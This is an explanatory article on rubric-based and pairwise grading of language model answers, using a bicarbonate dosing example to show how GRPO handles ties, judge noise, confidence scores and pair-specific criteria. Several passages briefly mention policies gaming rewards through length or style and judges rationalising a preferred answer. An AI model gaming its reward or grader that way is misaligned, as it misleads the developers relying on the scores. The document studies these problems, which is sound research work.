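# Pairwise grading against rubrics when every response passes

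## Rubric scores, pairwise choices and what a tie does to training

Rubric grading means scoring a language model's answers against a written list of requirements. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as replying to a patient, where no simple program can check whether the reply is accurate, complete and safe. Experts or a language model write down what a good reply must contain, and a judge checks the reply against each item. The resulting score can rank models on a benchmark or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

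Once a model is good enough that every answer meets every requirement, the rubric scores are all equal and don't show which answer is better. One remedy is to show the judge two answers, along with the rubric, and ask which is better.

### Scoring one response

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to one prompt, usually with a weight for each. A criterion is one item on the list, which a response either meets or fails (some schemes use a short scale instead). The judge is the language model or person applying the list. In pointwise grading the judge looks at one response at a time and compares it with nothing but the rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a widely cited paper on training with rubric scores, compute the score as a weighted average:

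score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it fails. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

Their medical training set has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One prompt describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer starts with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A orders the full 780 mEq, while Answer B orders 150 mEq without explaining why.

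| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 | failed | met |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | failed | failed |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | failed | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | met | met |
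| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 | met | met |
| Pitfall: leaves out the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 | fault present | fault present |

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reverse items with negative weights, so that an answer earns the weight as a positive score if it avoids the fault. Under this convention, the weights add up to 23. Answer A scores 10/23, or 0.43, and Answer B scores 18/23, or 0.78.

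In their own experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these numbers with four fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Answer B would then drop to 0.70. But an answer that meets all seven criteria scores 1.0 under any set of positive weights, because the numerator and denominator are the same sum. Changing the weights therefore cannot separate two responses that both pass every criterion.

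Some systems skip the arithmetic and have the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and their best-performing variant used it with marks from 1 to 10. With either method, the judge can make mistakes. Xie and colleagues checked 600 verdicts that GPT-4o had given on single criteria and found 90.9% agreement with a human reader after weighting. The disagreements were concentrated in soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. A score of 1.0 means that the judge found every criterion met, but the response may occasionally still fail one.

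### Choosing between two responses

In pairwise grading, the judge sees a prompt with two responses and names the better one. This is the older practice in the field, and the instructions are easier to write because nobody has to define "better" in advance. But as Xie and colleagues point out, the verdict combines every consideration into one choice and doesn't record which parts of a response were right or wrong. Rubric scores can also produce a pairwise choice, by subtracting one total from the other, but only when the totals differ.

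A single verdict is noisy, and a set of verdicts may even run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The usual way to extract an order is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each item a hidden strength, a positive number, and treats every verdict as a chance event governed by the two strengths. If response A has strength a and response B has strength b, then, in the form given by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,

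P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A should win three comparisons in four. In practice people work with the logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. Call that the score, and let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The strengths of 3 and 1 correspond to a gap of about 1.1, which again gives 75%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of zero gives 50%.

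The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. The scores therefore have no fixed zero and no pass mark, and eight dangerous answers could have exactly the same spread of scores as eight excellent ones. Rubric scores do have a pass mark, but they don't separate good responses from one another.

The formula is also the basis of the preference reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for any response. Developers collect pairs in which someone has marked one response as preferred, then train the model to make those choices probable by minimising the loss, −log P(preferred beats rejected), over the whole collection. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, and 0.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points higher. Although the model is trained on pairs,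 it scores each response separately.

### Why developers moved to rubrics

For some years, developers usually used preference reward models to train on open-ended tasks. Gunjal and colleagues argue for replacing them because they tend to learn superficial features of the preferred responses, such as length, formatting quirks and annotator biases, and because they need large volumes of comparisons. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that developers lose control. Their aims are expressed only in aggregate, across thousands of labels, so changing those aims means adjusting the labels or collecting new ones, whereas with a rubric the developer can edit a line.

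Rubric scores are also open to inspection, so anyone can see from the table why Answer B got 0.78 and what would raise it. A rubric leaves less room for length and style to decide the outcome, but only to the extent that the judge sticks to the criteria. A longer answer to the bicarbonate question gains nothing unless the extra text meets another criterion, and no criterion mentions bullet points.

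Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubric rewards and compared it with one trained using a judge that marked each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The advantage was small when the 1-to-10 judge also had a reference answer. None of the baselines was a preference reward model, so the paper's criticism of such models rests on the earlier work it cites, not on its own experiments. HealthBench is itself graded by rubric, and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, served as judge in training and in testing. Some of the HealthBench gain may therefore come from this similarity between training and testing, which is less likely to explain the smaller gain on the multiple-choice test.

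In a further experiment that bears more directly on ties, Gunjal and colleagues started from roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, paired a practitioner-approved answer with a deliberately altered copy, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved the count for judges of every size, most of all for small ones. This is good evidence that a rubric helps a judge find a planted flaw, but weak evidence about pairs without one, which are mostly what a policy will produce once it has learned its rubrics well. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also favour rubrics and consider them harder to game than Bradley-Terry reward models, but they concede that the narrowness that keeps irrelevant features out of the score also lets excellent and great responses tie.

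### How GRPO turns scores into training

What a tie costs depends on the training method. Rubric rewards commonly go together with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model in training goes by the name of the policy. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, which form a group. The judge gives each response a reward, here its rubric score. The algorithm then takes the group's average as its standard of comparison and works out an advantage for every response:

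advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes every token (a word or fragment of a word) in that response somewhat more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm limits how far one update can move the policy, and a separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical question answering, used eight.

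GRPO is appealing because it uses fewer resources than PPO, an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. The drawback is that the absolute level of the rewards has no effect on training, because GRPO scores each response only relative to the others in its group.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences, at least in part. Suppose seven of eight responses score 1.0 and the eighth misses one criterion. The eighth gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each. These figures are the same whether the missed criterion was worth one or five points out of 23, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the judge misread the eighth response, training still corrects the policy as strongly as it would for a real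 miss.

### Eight perfect scores

If all eight responses score 1.0, the average is also 1.0, so the numerator is zero for every response. The standard deviation is zero too, and practical versions of the formula add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the rewards don't push the policy to make any of the responses more or less likely. The penalty for drifting may still pull the policy back towards the reference copy, but that pull doesn't depend on the judge's scores. With seven criteria and one judge call per criterion for each response, grading the group still takes 56 calls.

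Eight scores of 0.43 would also provide no training signal. The same would be true if eight responses met different criteria but the weights of those criteria added up to the same total, a case that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) discusses.

Blank groups are common enough to matter. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model that alternated between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them. At five points in training, they ran the same 100 prompts and counted the groups whose rewards were exactly equal. The share was 32% at step 200, stayed between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and reached 44% at step 1,000. Over the second half of the run, the model's average on five outside benchmarks went from 60.8 to 61.0. With only 100 prompts, each percentage could be off by perhaps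 ten points. The count also includes ties at every level of reward, so it doesn't show how often every response in a group passed. The eight responses in a tied group may be near copies of one another, or they may differ in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

A tie is a fault only if the responses differ in quality. If eight responses are equally good, an advantage of zero is correct, and it makes sense to move on to a harder prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that rewards should vary whenever the responses differ in quality. Two answers to the bicarbonate question could both meet all seven criteria, even though one warns that bicarbonate lowers the patient's potassium, which needs watching, and the other claims that potassium will rise. No criterion mentions potassium, so both answers score 1.0, and GRPO gives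 the correct warning and the error the same advantage.

A physician who read the two answers side by side would choose at once, and a capable judge model might do the same, so pairwise comparison could rank responses that a rubric scores equally. But most pairs of passing answers will not differ by anything as obvious as a false statement about potassium. A judge that has passed both responses on every criterion may not be able to rank them consistently. Its ranking may also reflect length, style or which response came first, the influences that developers adopted rubrics to keep out, rather than quality. A wrong order is worse for training than a tie, because a tied group wastes computation but leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a group sorted by length would teach it to write longer answers.

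## Why good responses tie, and what the criterion scores can still show

Two responses can get the same rubric score for four different reasons, and comparison helps with only some of them.

### Four kinds of tie

Two responses may earn the same total from different criteria. In the bicarbonate example, Answer B scored 18/23 because it neither explained the partial dose (4 points) nor mentioned the risk of overcorrection (1 point). Suppose an Answer C covers both but gives the figure of 780 mEq without the working (3 points) and doesn't say how severe the acidosis is (2 points). It also scores 18/23. The judge's verdicts on the two answers differ on four criteria, but the totals don't show this. A pairwise comparison could break the tie, and a physician might prefer Answer C because it warns about overcorrection. But the rubric's author gave the two sets of omissions equal weight, perhaps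 on purpose, so choosing a winner means overruling or refining the weights. This kind of tie cannot happen when both responses pass everything, because only one set of verdicts produces a perfect score.

Responses that pass every criterion may still differ in how well they meet each one. One answer justifies the partial correction by saying that it is safer. Another explains that too much bicarbonate can make the blood alkaline and overload the patient with sodium, and says when to repeat the blood test. Both pass, because a yes-or-no verdict records only whether a response meets the criterion. ConRub-Med's three-state scoring adds a level, but responses can tie at the top of any scale. Pairwise comparison suits this case well because the judge can compare the two explanations directly while still applying the rubric.

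The responses may also differ in something the rubric doesn't list, as with the two answers that disagree about potassium. A judge comparing them can take this into account unless its instructions strictly limit it to the seven criteria.

The responses may also not differ in any way that matters, for instance when two answers give the same advice in different words. Neither is better, so the tie in the rubric scores is correct and any winner the judge names is an artefact. But eight scores of 1.0 look the same whether the responses differ in degree, differ in something the rubric omits, or don't differ at all.

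### Why a near tie can do more harm than a tie

When one response in a group of eight misses a single criterion, GRPO gives it the same large negative advantage however few points the criterion carries, even if the judge misread a response that deserved full marks. On a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, the misread response scores 0.9 and the other seven score 1.0, so its advantage is

(0.9 − 0.9875) / 0.0354 ≈ −2.47

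where 0.9875 is the group's average and 0.0354 is the sample standard deviation. (The population version gives the −2.65 of the earlier example.) If the eighth response had scored 0, the average would be 0.875, the standard deviation would be 0.354, and the advantage would again be −2.47. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* proves the general rule: adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. Training therefore pushes the policy away from a faultless answer as hard as it would from a worthless one. With an exact tie, it would have done nothing.

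Leaving out the division would keep small gaps small. The eighth response would get −0.0875 for a score of 0.9 and −0.875 for a score of 0. However, the policy would learn very little from small but real differences between good responses.

Misreadings of this kind are probably common. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports a test in which GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, gave every verdict three times. When the majority verdict was that a response contained what the criterion described, an average of 1.6% of the individual verdicts were that it did not. Grading eight responses on ten criteria takes 80 verdicts. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, about 72% of groups in which every response deserved full marks would contain at least one false failure. The real share is likely to be lower, because the errors cluster. In a separate sample, repeated verdicts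 agreed 94.9% of the time overall but only 88.9% of the time on criteria that the policy sometimes met and sometimes failed. On the other hand, repeating verdicts reveals only random errors and misses any misreading that the judge makes all three times.

The effect on rankings is larger than one might expect from an error rate of 1.6%. Pairs of responses with different point totals kept their order on a second grading 77.5% of the time on a medical dataset and 70.6% on a science dataset, both with machine-written rubrics. On the science dataset from Gunjal and colleagues, they did so 63.8% of the time. Many of the gaps between totals must have come from one or two uncertain verdicts.

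In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's noise while training agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. For one example query, the spread of scores across responses in a single round of grading was comparable to the variation in each response's score over repeated rounds. Since single-round scores include the judge's noise, little of the spread may have come from differences in quality. The evidence is thin because it covers only one query, the judge gave overall marks instead of verdicts on criteria, and the paper shows the result in a chart without stating the values.

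Their explanation doesn't depend on that one measurement. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike, so the true spread in quality shrinks while the judge's noise stays the same or grows. GRPO then divides by a shrinking standard deviation, which scales the noise up. Suppose quality and noise are both normally distributed. If they have the same spread, the scores rank a random pair of responses correctly 75% of the time. If the spread in quality falls to a quarter of the noise, that drops to 58%, but the advantages are as large as before.

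Random errors affect different responses in different groups, so over thousands of groups they partly cancel out and mainly slow learning. Errors with a pattern don't cancel out, because they keep pushing the policy in the same direction. This happens if, for example, the judge tends to miss advice that comes late in a long paragraph. Zhang and colleagues report that GRPO with pointwise scores left their travel agent's average win rate unchanged at 16.4%. That is consistent with training on noise, but the judge in that run saw only the final answers and not the steps that led to them, which could also explain the lack of progress.

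### Using the pattern of verdicts

Comparison is not the only way to separate tied responses. A sum of points discards the information about which criteria a response met, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tries to recover it. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates how much each question reveals about a pupil's ability. The paper's method, Rubric Response Theory, applies the same idea to criteria. It assumes that each response has a single hidden quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality:

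P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A response whose quality matches a criterion's difficulty therefore has an even chance of passing. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and developers keep updating it with new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole set of verdicts, with a penalty for extreme values:

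reward = the z that maximises [ log P(verdict 1) + … + log P(verdict K) − z²/2 ]

Here P(verdict) is the formula above for a pass, and one minus it for a failure.

Suppose two criteria have equal points and a discrimination of 1. One has difficulty 0, so half of average responses pass it, and the other has difficulty 2, so only about 2% do. A response that passes only the easier criterion gets a reward of 0.43, while one that passes only the harder criterion gets 0.61. The two responses would tie if their points were added. Meeting another criterion always raises the reward, so the method can reverse the order given by adding points only if each response passes a criterion that the other fails.

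The choice between Answers B and C would then depend on which of their omissions concern hard criteria. This is a questionable basis for a medical judgement. The points that the rubric's author assigned for importance don't affect the reward, so a rare refinement may count more than an essential step that most responses get right. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that trades completeness against brevity.

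With discrimination fixed at 1, the method separated 83.3% of the pairs with equal numbers of passes on the medical dataset and 39.3% on the science dataset. But many of those pairs already had different point totals, because the criteria carry different weights. Compared with point totals, the method reduced the share of tied pairs in groups of eight only from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical dataset and from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science dataset. It almost never gives exactly the same reward to two different sets of verdicts, so nearly all the pairs that stayed tied must have had identical verdicts. These pairs make up more than nine in ten of the original ties on the science dataset. They include pairs that failed the same criteria as well as pairs that passed everything.

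The new distinctions carry some signal, though the gain in reliability is modest. When the method's parameters were fitted separately for each rubric, pairs of responses with different scores kept their order on a second grading 73.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for point totals. In simulations where the judge was too lenient with long responses, the training signal strayed further from the correct one under Rubric Response Theory than under a simple count of criteria met, in all 19 settings tested.

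The training results depended on the policy. With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of criteria met on four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, mostly on criteria that the untrained model often failed. The difference was −0.2 points with Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 with Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. The effect on length was more consistent, with a shorter median response than under ordinary GRPO for all three policies on all four datasets. With Qwen3.5-2B, response length grew by 22% during training, compared with 134% under ordinary GRPO.

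None of this helps when every response passes every criterion. Responses with identical verdicts get identical rewards, whatever the difficulties of the criteria. In the example with two criteria, eight responses that pass both all get a reward of 1.39. The method also doesn't soften the false failure described earlier. Seven responses get the same reward, the eighth gets a lower one, and after GRPO's division the eighth's advantage is again −2.47.

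The theory explains why a rubric stops being informative when nearly every response passes. A verdict is most informative about quality when the chance of passing is 50%. At a 99% chance, it carries about a ninth as much information (measured as Fisher information), and the amount keeps falling towards zero as responses improve.

### Using the judge's confidence

When the verdicts are identical, the judge's probabilities may still differ. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each candidate, and a judge that answers "true" may have been almost certain or barely decided. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, replace the verdict on each criterion with the margin between the two probabilities:

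d = P("true") − P("false")

Each d lies between −1 and 1, and the score is the same weighted average, with d in place of the yes-or-no verdict. Suppose two answers to the bicarbonate question pass all seven criteria, so both would score 1.0 with yes-or-no verdicts. For the first answer, the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.99 on every criterion, so each margin is 0.98 and the score is 0.98. For the second, it gives the same probability on six criteria, but on the explanation of the partial dose (4 of the 23 points) it gives "true" only 0.70 and "false" 0.30. That margin is 0.40, which lowers the score to 0.88.

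Jiang and colleagues train the judge rather than relying on the raw confidence of an ordinary model. They alternate its training with that of a second model, which writes the rubrics. Both start from Qwen-3-8B. After a warm-up on labels from GPT-5-mini, the training uses only pairs of responses in which one is known to be preferred. The judge grades each response alone, several times. A grading of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a grading of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average. This should make the probabilities track quality as well as certainty. But if the people or models who labelled the pairs favoured long answers, the judge can learn to do so too, and scores that appear to measure only the rubric would also reflect length.

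The paper tests the probabilities on pairs from two instruction-following benchmarks, and repeats the test with random numbers in their place. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's counts.

| | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts: correct / tied / wrong | 312 / 140 / 36 | 255 / 115 / 74 |
| Tied pairs put in the right order by probabilities | 98 (70%) | 68 (59%) |
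| Tied pairs put in the right order by random numbers | 63 (45%) | 67 (58%) |
| Correct pairs that stayed correct with probabilities | 305 | 234 |
| Wrong pairs that became correct with probabilities | 5 | 13 |
| All pairs correct with probabilities | 408 (84%) | 315 (71%) |
| Expected result of keeping the verdicts and tossing a coin for ties | 382 (78%) | 312.5 (70%) |

On InfoBench, the probabilities clearly contain information that is lost in the verdicts. On IFBench, they ordered 68 of the 115 tied pairs correctly, and the random numbers ordered 67. Chance would give 57 or 58 on average, so the random numbers did somewhat better than expected, but the probabilities' advantage over chance is still borderline. The probabilities also reversed 21 pairs that the verdicts had ordered correctly, so the overall result is about the same as keeping the verdicts and breaking the ties at random.

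Even the better result may not carry over to responses that deserve full marks. To build the InfoBench pairs, Jiang and colleagues sampled two responses from the same model and used the benchmark's checker to find which instructions each had violated. In many of the tied pairs, one response probably had a real fault that the judge's verdicts missed but that made the judge less confident. Using that confidence can correct some misreadings, but the result doesn't show that a judge is more confident about the better of two faultless responses.

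Ties seem to matter a good deal on such tests. When commercial models were prompted to write and apply rubrics, the judge was right on 82.2% of the InfoBench pairs if it saw both responses together, but on only 44.8% if it scored them separately. Guessing would give 50%, so ties presumably counted as errors. When Qwen-3-8B did both, the gap was much smaller (74.6% against 69.9%).

The trained judge's scores also worked as rewards for GRPO, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 56.1 to 65.4 on an average of instruction-following and preference benchmarks. The model reached 63.0 with rewards from Skywork, a preference reward model, and 63.6 with rewards from a version of the judge that had only the warm-up. These comparisons test the whole system. The paper doesn't report a policy trained with yes-or-no verdicts from the same judge, so it is unclear how much the probabilities contributed.

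The judge's confidence can also differ between equally good answers. An answer that recommends "150 mEq over four hours" matches the criterion word for word. One that recommends 2.3 mEq per kilogram over the same period gives a 65 kg man the same dose, but the judge has to do the multiplication and may be less sure of its verdict, which would lower the score for identical medical advice. When two answers both meet a criterion but one explains more fully, the probability might be higher for the fuller answer, or it might already be close to 1 for both, because the judge is asked only whether a response meets the criterion, not how well.

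Using probabilities as scores can make matters worse when the responses don't really differ. Eight equivalent answers that would have tied at 1.0 might instead score between 0.978 and 0.982. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, which turns this noise into advantages of ordinary size, whereas an exact tie would have been harmless. Probabilities also don't capture differences that the rubric doesn't list. The judge may be certain, correctly, that both answers about potassium meet all seven criteria.

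## How a comparison is tied to a rubric

The judge's instructions determine whether a difference outside the rubric may decide a comparison. Answers D and E make a good test because both pass all seven criteria, even though D gives the correct warning about potassium and E makes the false claim about it.

### One verdict on the whole rubric

In the simplest design, the judge reads the prompt, both responses and the complete rubric, and names one winner. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, Rubric-ARM, in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. One model writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A second model reads the rubric with the two responses, comments on each criterion, justifies its decision and picks a winner, with no option to declare a tie.

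Xu and colleagues train the rubric writer and the judge in turn on labelled preference pairs, as in Rubric-ARROW. The judge receives one reward for picking the preferred response and another for following the format, which includes a comment on every criterion. The rubric writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. They report an average gain of 4.7% over earlier judges on preference-prediction benchmarks.

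The rubric only loosely constrains this judge's choice. The reward for accuracy depends on the final choice, not on whether it follows from the comments. The judge could find Answers D and E equal on all seven criteria and still pick D for its potassium warning, which would be correct. It could also pick E just because it is longer.

Although the judge has to name a winner in each comparison, the reward used to train a policy can still be a tie. Xu and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and average the results, so a response gets 1, 0.5 or 0. A response that wins only when it comes first gets 0.5, which works as a tie. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks it in both orders, so a longer answer of the same quality gets the full reward.

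Moonshot AI used a comparison of this kind for Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in July 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own work on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. It writes several responses to a prompt, then ranks them by comparing pairs using three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the company's values for the assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop the model from gaming the reward, and human annotators write further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

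Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but it deliberately lets K2 weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", so differences outside the rubrics may count. The report presents this freedom as an advantage because it lets the critic adapt as the policy changes. The critic first learns to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it with results from tasks that have checkable answers, expecting that practice at recognising correct solutions will also improve its judgement of essays. Moonshot claims improvements in creative writing and several other areas, but the passage on the method gives no figures for them. K2 is therefore evidence that a large developer found the approach usable, but not that the comparisons were accurate. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't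 enlarge small gaps in reward as GRPO does.

### A verdict on every criterion

Asking for a separate comparison on each criterion leaves less room for unlisted considerations. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does this partly, covering all the criteria in a single call. Its judge marks each response pass or fail on each criterion, picks the better response on that criterion, with a reason, and names an overall winner. The judge must use only the listed criteria and ignore length, polish and style unless a criterion asks for them.

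These strict instructions require the judge to choose A or B overall when comparing Answers D and E, even though no criterion mentions the only medically important difference between them. A judge that follows the instructions can only guess or rely on some trivial difference in how well the answers meet the seven criteria.

The problem disappears if the judge gives only the verdicts on the criteria and a program adds them up. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a formula for this in *Open Rubric System*, a paper from Alibaba. Each verdict v is a whole number from −2 to 2. It is positive if the first response is better on that criterion, negative if the second is better, and 0 if they are equal. The overall result is the weighted average:

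s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If Answers D and E are equally good on all seven criteria, every verdict is 0, so s is 0 and the comparison is a tie. If D explains the partial correction a little better and the answers are equally good on the other six criteria, the verdict on that criterion (4 of the 23 points) is +1, so s is 4/23, or about 0.17, and D wins.

Differences that the rubric doesn't list aren't supposed to affect the result, but they still may. Even if the sum is computed outside the judge, a judge that has spotted the false statement about potassium may mark Answer E down for its use of the patient's blood values, a criterion on which the two answers are equal.

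### Criteria written for the pair

Jia and colleagues apply their formula to criteria that the judge writes after seeing both responses. They argue that a fixed rubric cannot anticipate which qualities will matter in a particular comparison. Their Open Rubric System, or OpenRS, starts from a guideline that they call a meta-rubric. It covers general principles such as accuracy, completeness and avoiding padding, and guides the judge in writing and weighting criteria. Developers can extend it for a particular domain. The judge itself is an ordinary language model with no special training, and it works through these steps in one long answer:

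1. It analyses the question and lists red lines, meaning safety risks, instructions that a response must not break and facts that it must not get wrong.
2. It finds between one and five decisive differences between the responses and labels each one as a veto, core, important or a highlight. It has to do this before thinking about what a good answer would look like.
3. It turns the differences into criteria.
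4. It compares the responses on each criterion and gives a verdict, which may be "same".

The table shows how this might go for Answers D and E. The criteria, weights and verdicts are invented, and positive verdicts favour D.

| Criterion written for this pair | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly what bicarbonate does to potassium (core) | 5 | +2 | 10 |
| Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit (important) | 3 | −1 | −3 |
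| Gives the dose in the first line (highlight) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The result is s = 6/9, or 0.67. Answer D wins even though E is better on two of the three criteria. If the judge added a fourth criterion with weight 3 and found the answers equal on it, s would fall to 6/12, or 0.5. D would still win, but by a smaller margin, which matters if the margin is used as a reward.

The judge might instead decide that the false statement about potassium crosses a factual red line. The paper's formula allows verdicts only up to 2, but its judge prompt requires ±100 when one response crosses a red line and the other doesn't. Then s would be 496/9, or about 55, and no ordinary criterion could outweigh that verdict. If both answers made the same false statement, the verdict on that point would be 0, because a comparison doesn't penalise a fault that both responses share.

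OpenRS therefore needs absolute checks as well. For requirements that a program can verify on a single response, such as a word limit, a format or a known correct answer, it tests each response alone. Developers can use a check as a hard gate, which a response must pass whatever the comparison says, or add the result to the reward:

reward = s + γ × (checks passed − checks failed)

Here s comes from comparing the response with a reference response from the same group, and γ sets how much the checks count. The additive version is weaker than a gate because a response that fails a check can still outscore one that passes. With γ = 1 and a single check, a response that fails the check but wins its comparison by the full 2 points gets a reward of 1, while one that passes but loses by 0.5 gets 0.5. If every response passes every check, the second term is the same for all of them and the comparison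 alone decides their order.

An OpenRS judge may count any difference if it writes a criterion for it. Answers D and E require this, but it also means the rubric does little to restrain the judge, which chooses the criteria, their importance and the verdicts after reading both responses. It could pick a favourite first and then write criteria to suit. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully prevent this. The written criteria let a developer see what decided a comparison, but not whether the preference came first. The guideline also explicitly allows style to count, since it calls for vivid metaphors and memorable sentences, among other things.

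Other systems restrict what the criteria may contain. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model reads responses ranked from best to worst and writes a rubric that must apply to any response to the request. Under its instructions, no item may refer to a concrete fact or topic, which would exclude a criterion about potassium but allow one about describing side effects accurately. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a model writes criteria from a pair whose preferred response it already knows, and revises them if they don't reproduce that preference. An OpenRS judge doesn't see a preference label for its pair, so it can't simply rationalise a known answer. Human preferences still shape the guideline, because Jia and colleagues refined its wording with an automated search for the version that best matched about 2,000 labelled pairs.

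### How well OpenRS works

Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS on four benchmarks whose responses are already labelled as better or worse. RM-Bench contains subtle errors in content and varies the style to distract the judge. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. RewardBench 2 is a broad mix. PPE records the votes of real users, and they used its Chinese part. They mainly compared OpenRS with Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models (called preference reward models above). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

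| Method | RewardBench 2 | PPE (Chinese) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| *Variants of OpenRS, Qwen3-235B* | | | | | |
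| Scores each response alone | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Writes criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – | – |
| Sees both responses but skips the list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Uses the guideline as it was before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 | – | – | – |

OpenRS with the large judge beats the best scalar reward model by 5.1 points on average. (The four Skywork figures actually average 84.1, which would make the gain 5.3.) The judge has 235 billion parameters and the reward model has 8 billion. When both use Qwen3-8B, OpenRS still leads by 5.0 points, but the lead comes entirely from RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The reward model does better on users' votes and on RewardBench 2, where the gap is widest in the relevance category (96.4 for the reward model, 54.2 for OpenRS). A small judge that writes out its reasoning seems better at finding errors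 than at predicting what people like.

Much of the gain over reward models doesn't depend on comparing responses. The variant that scores each response alone comes within 2 points of full OpenRS on RM-Bench and within 1 point on JudgeBench. Comparison adds more on RewardBench 2 (4.6 points) and the most on users' votes (6.1 points), where quality is largely a matter of degree and taste.

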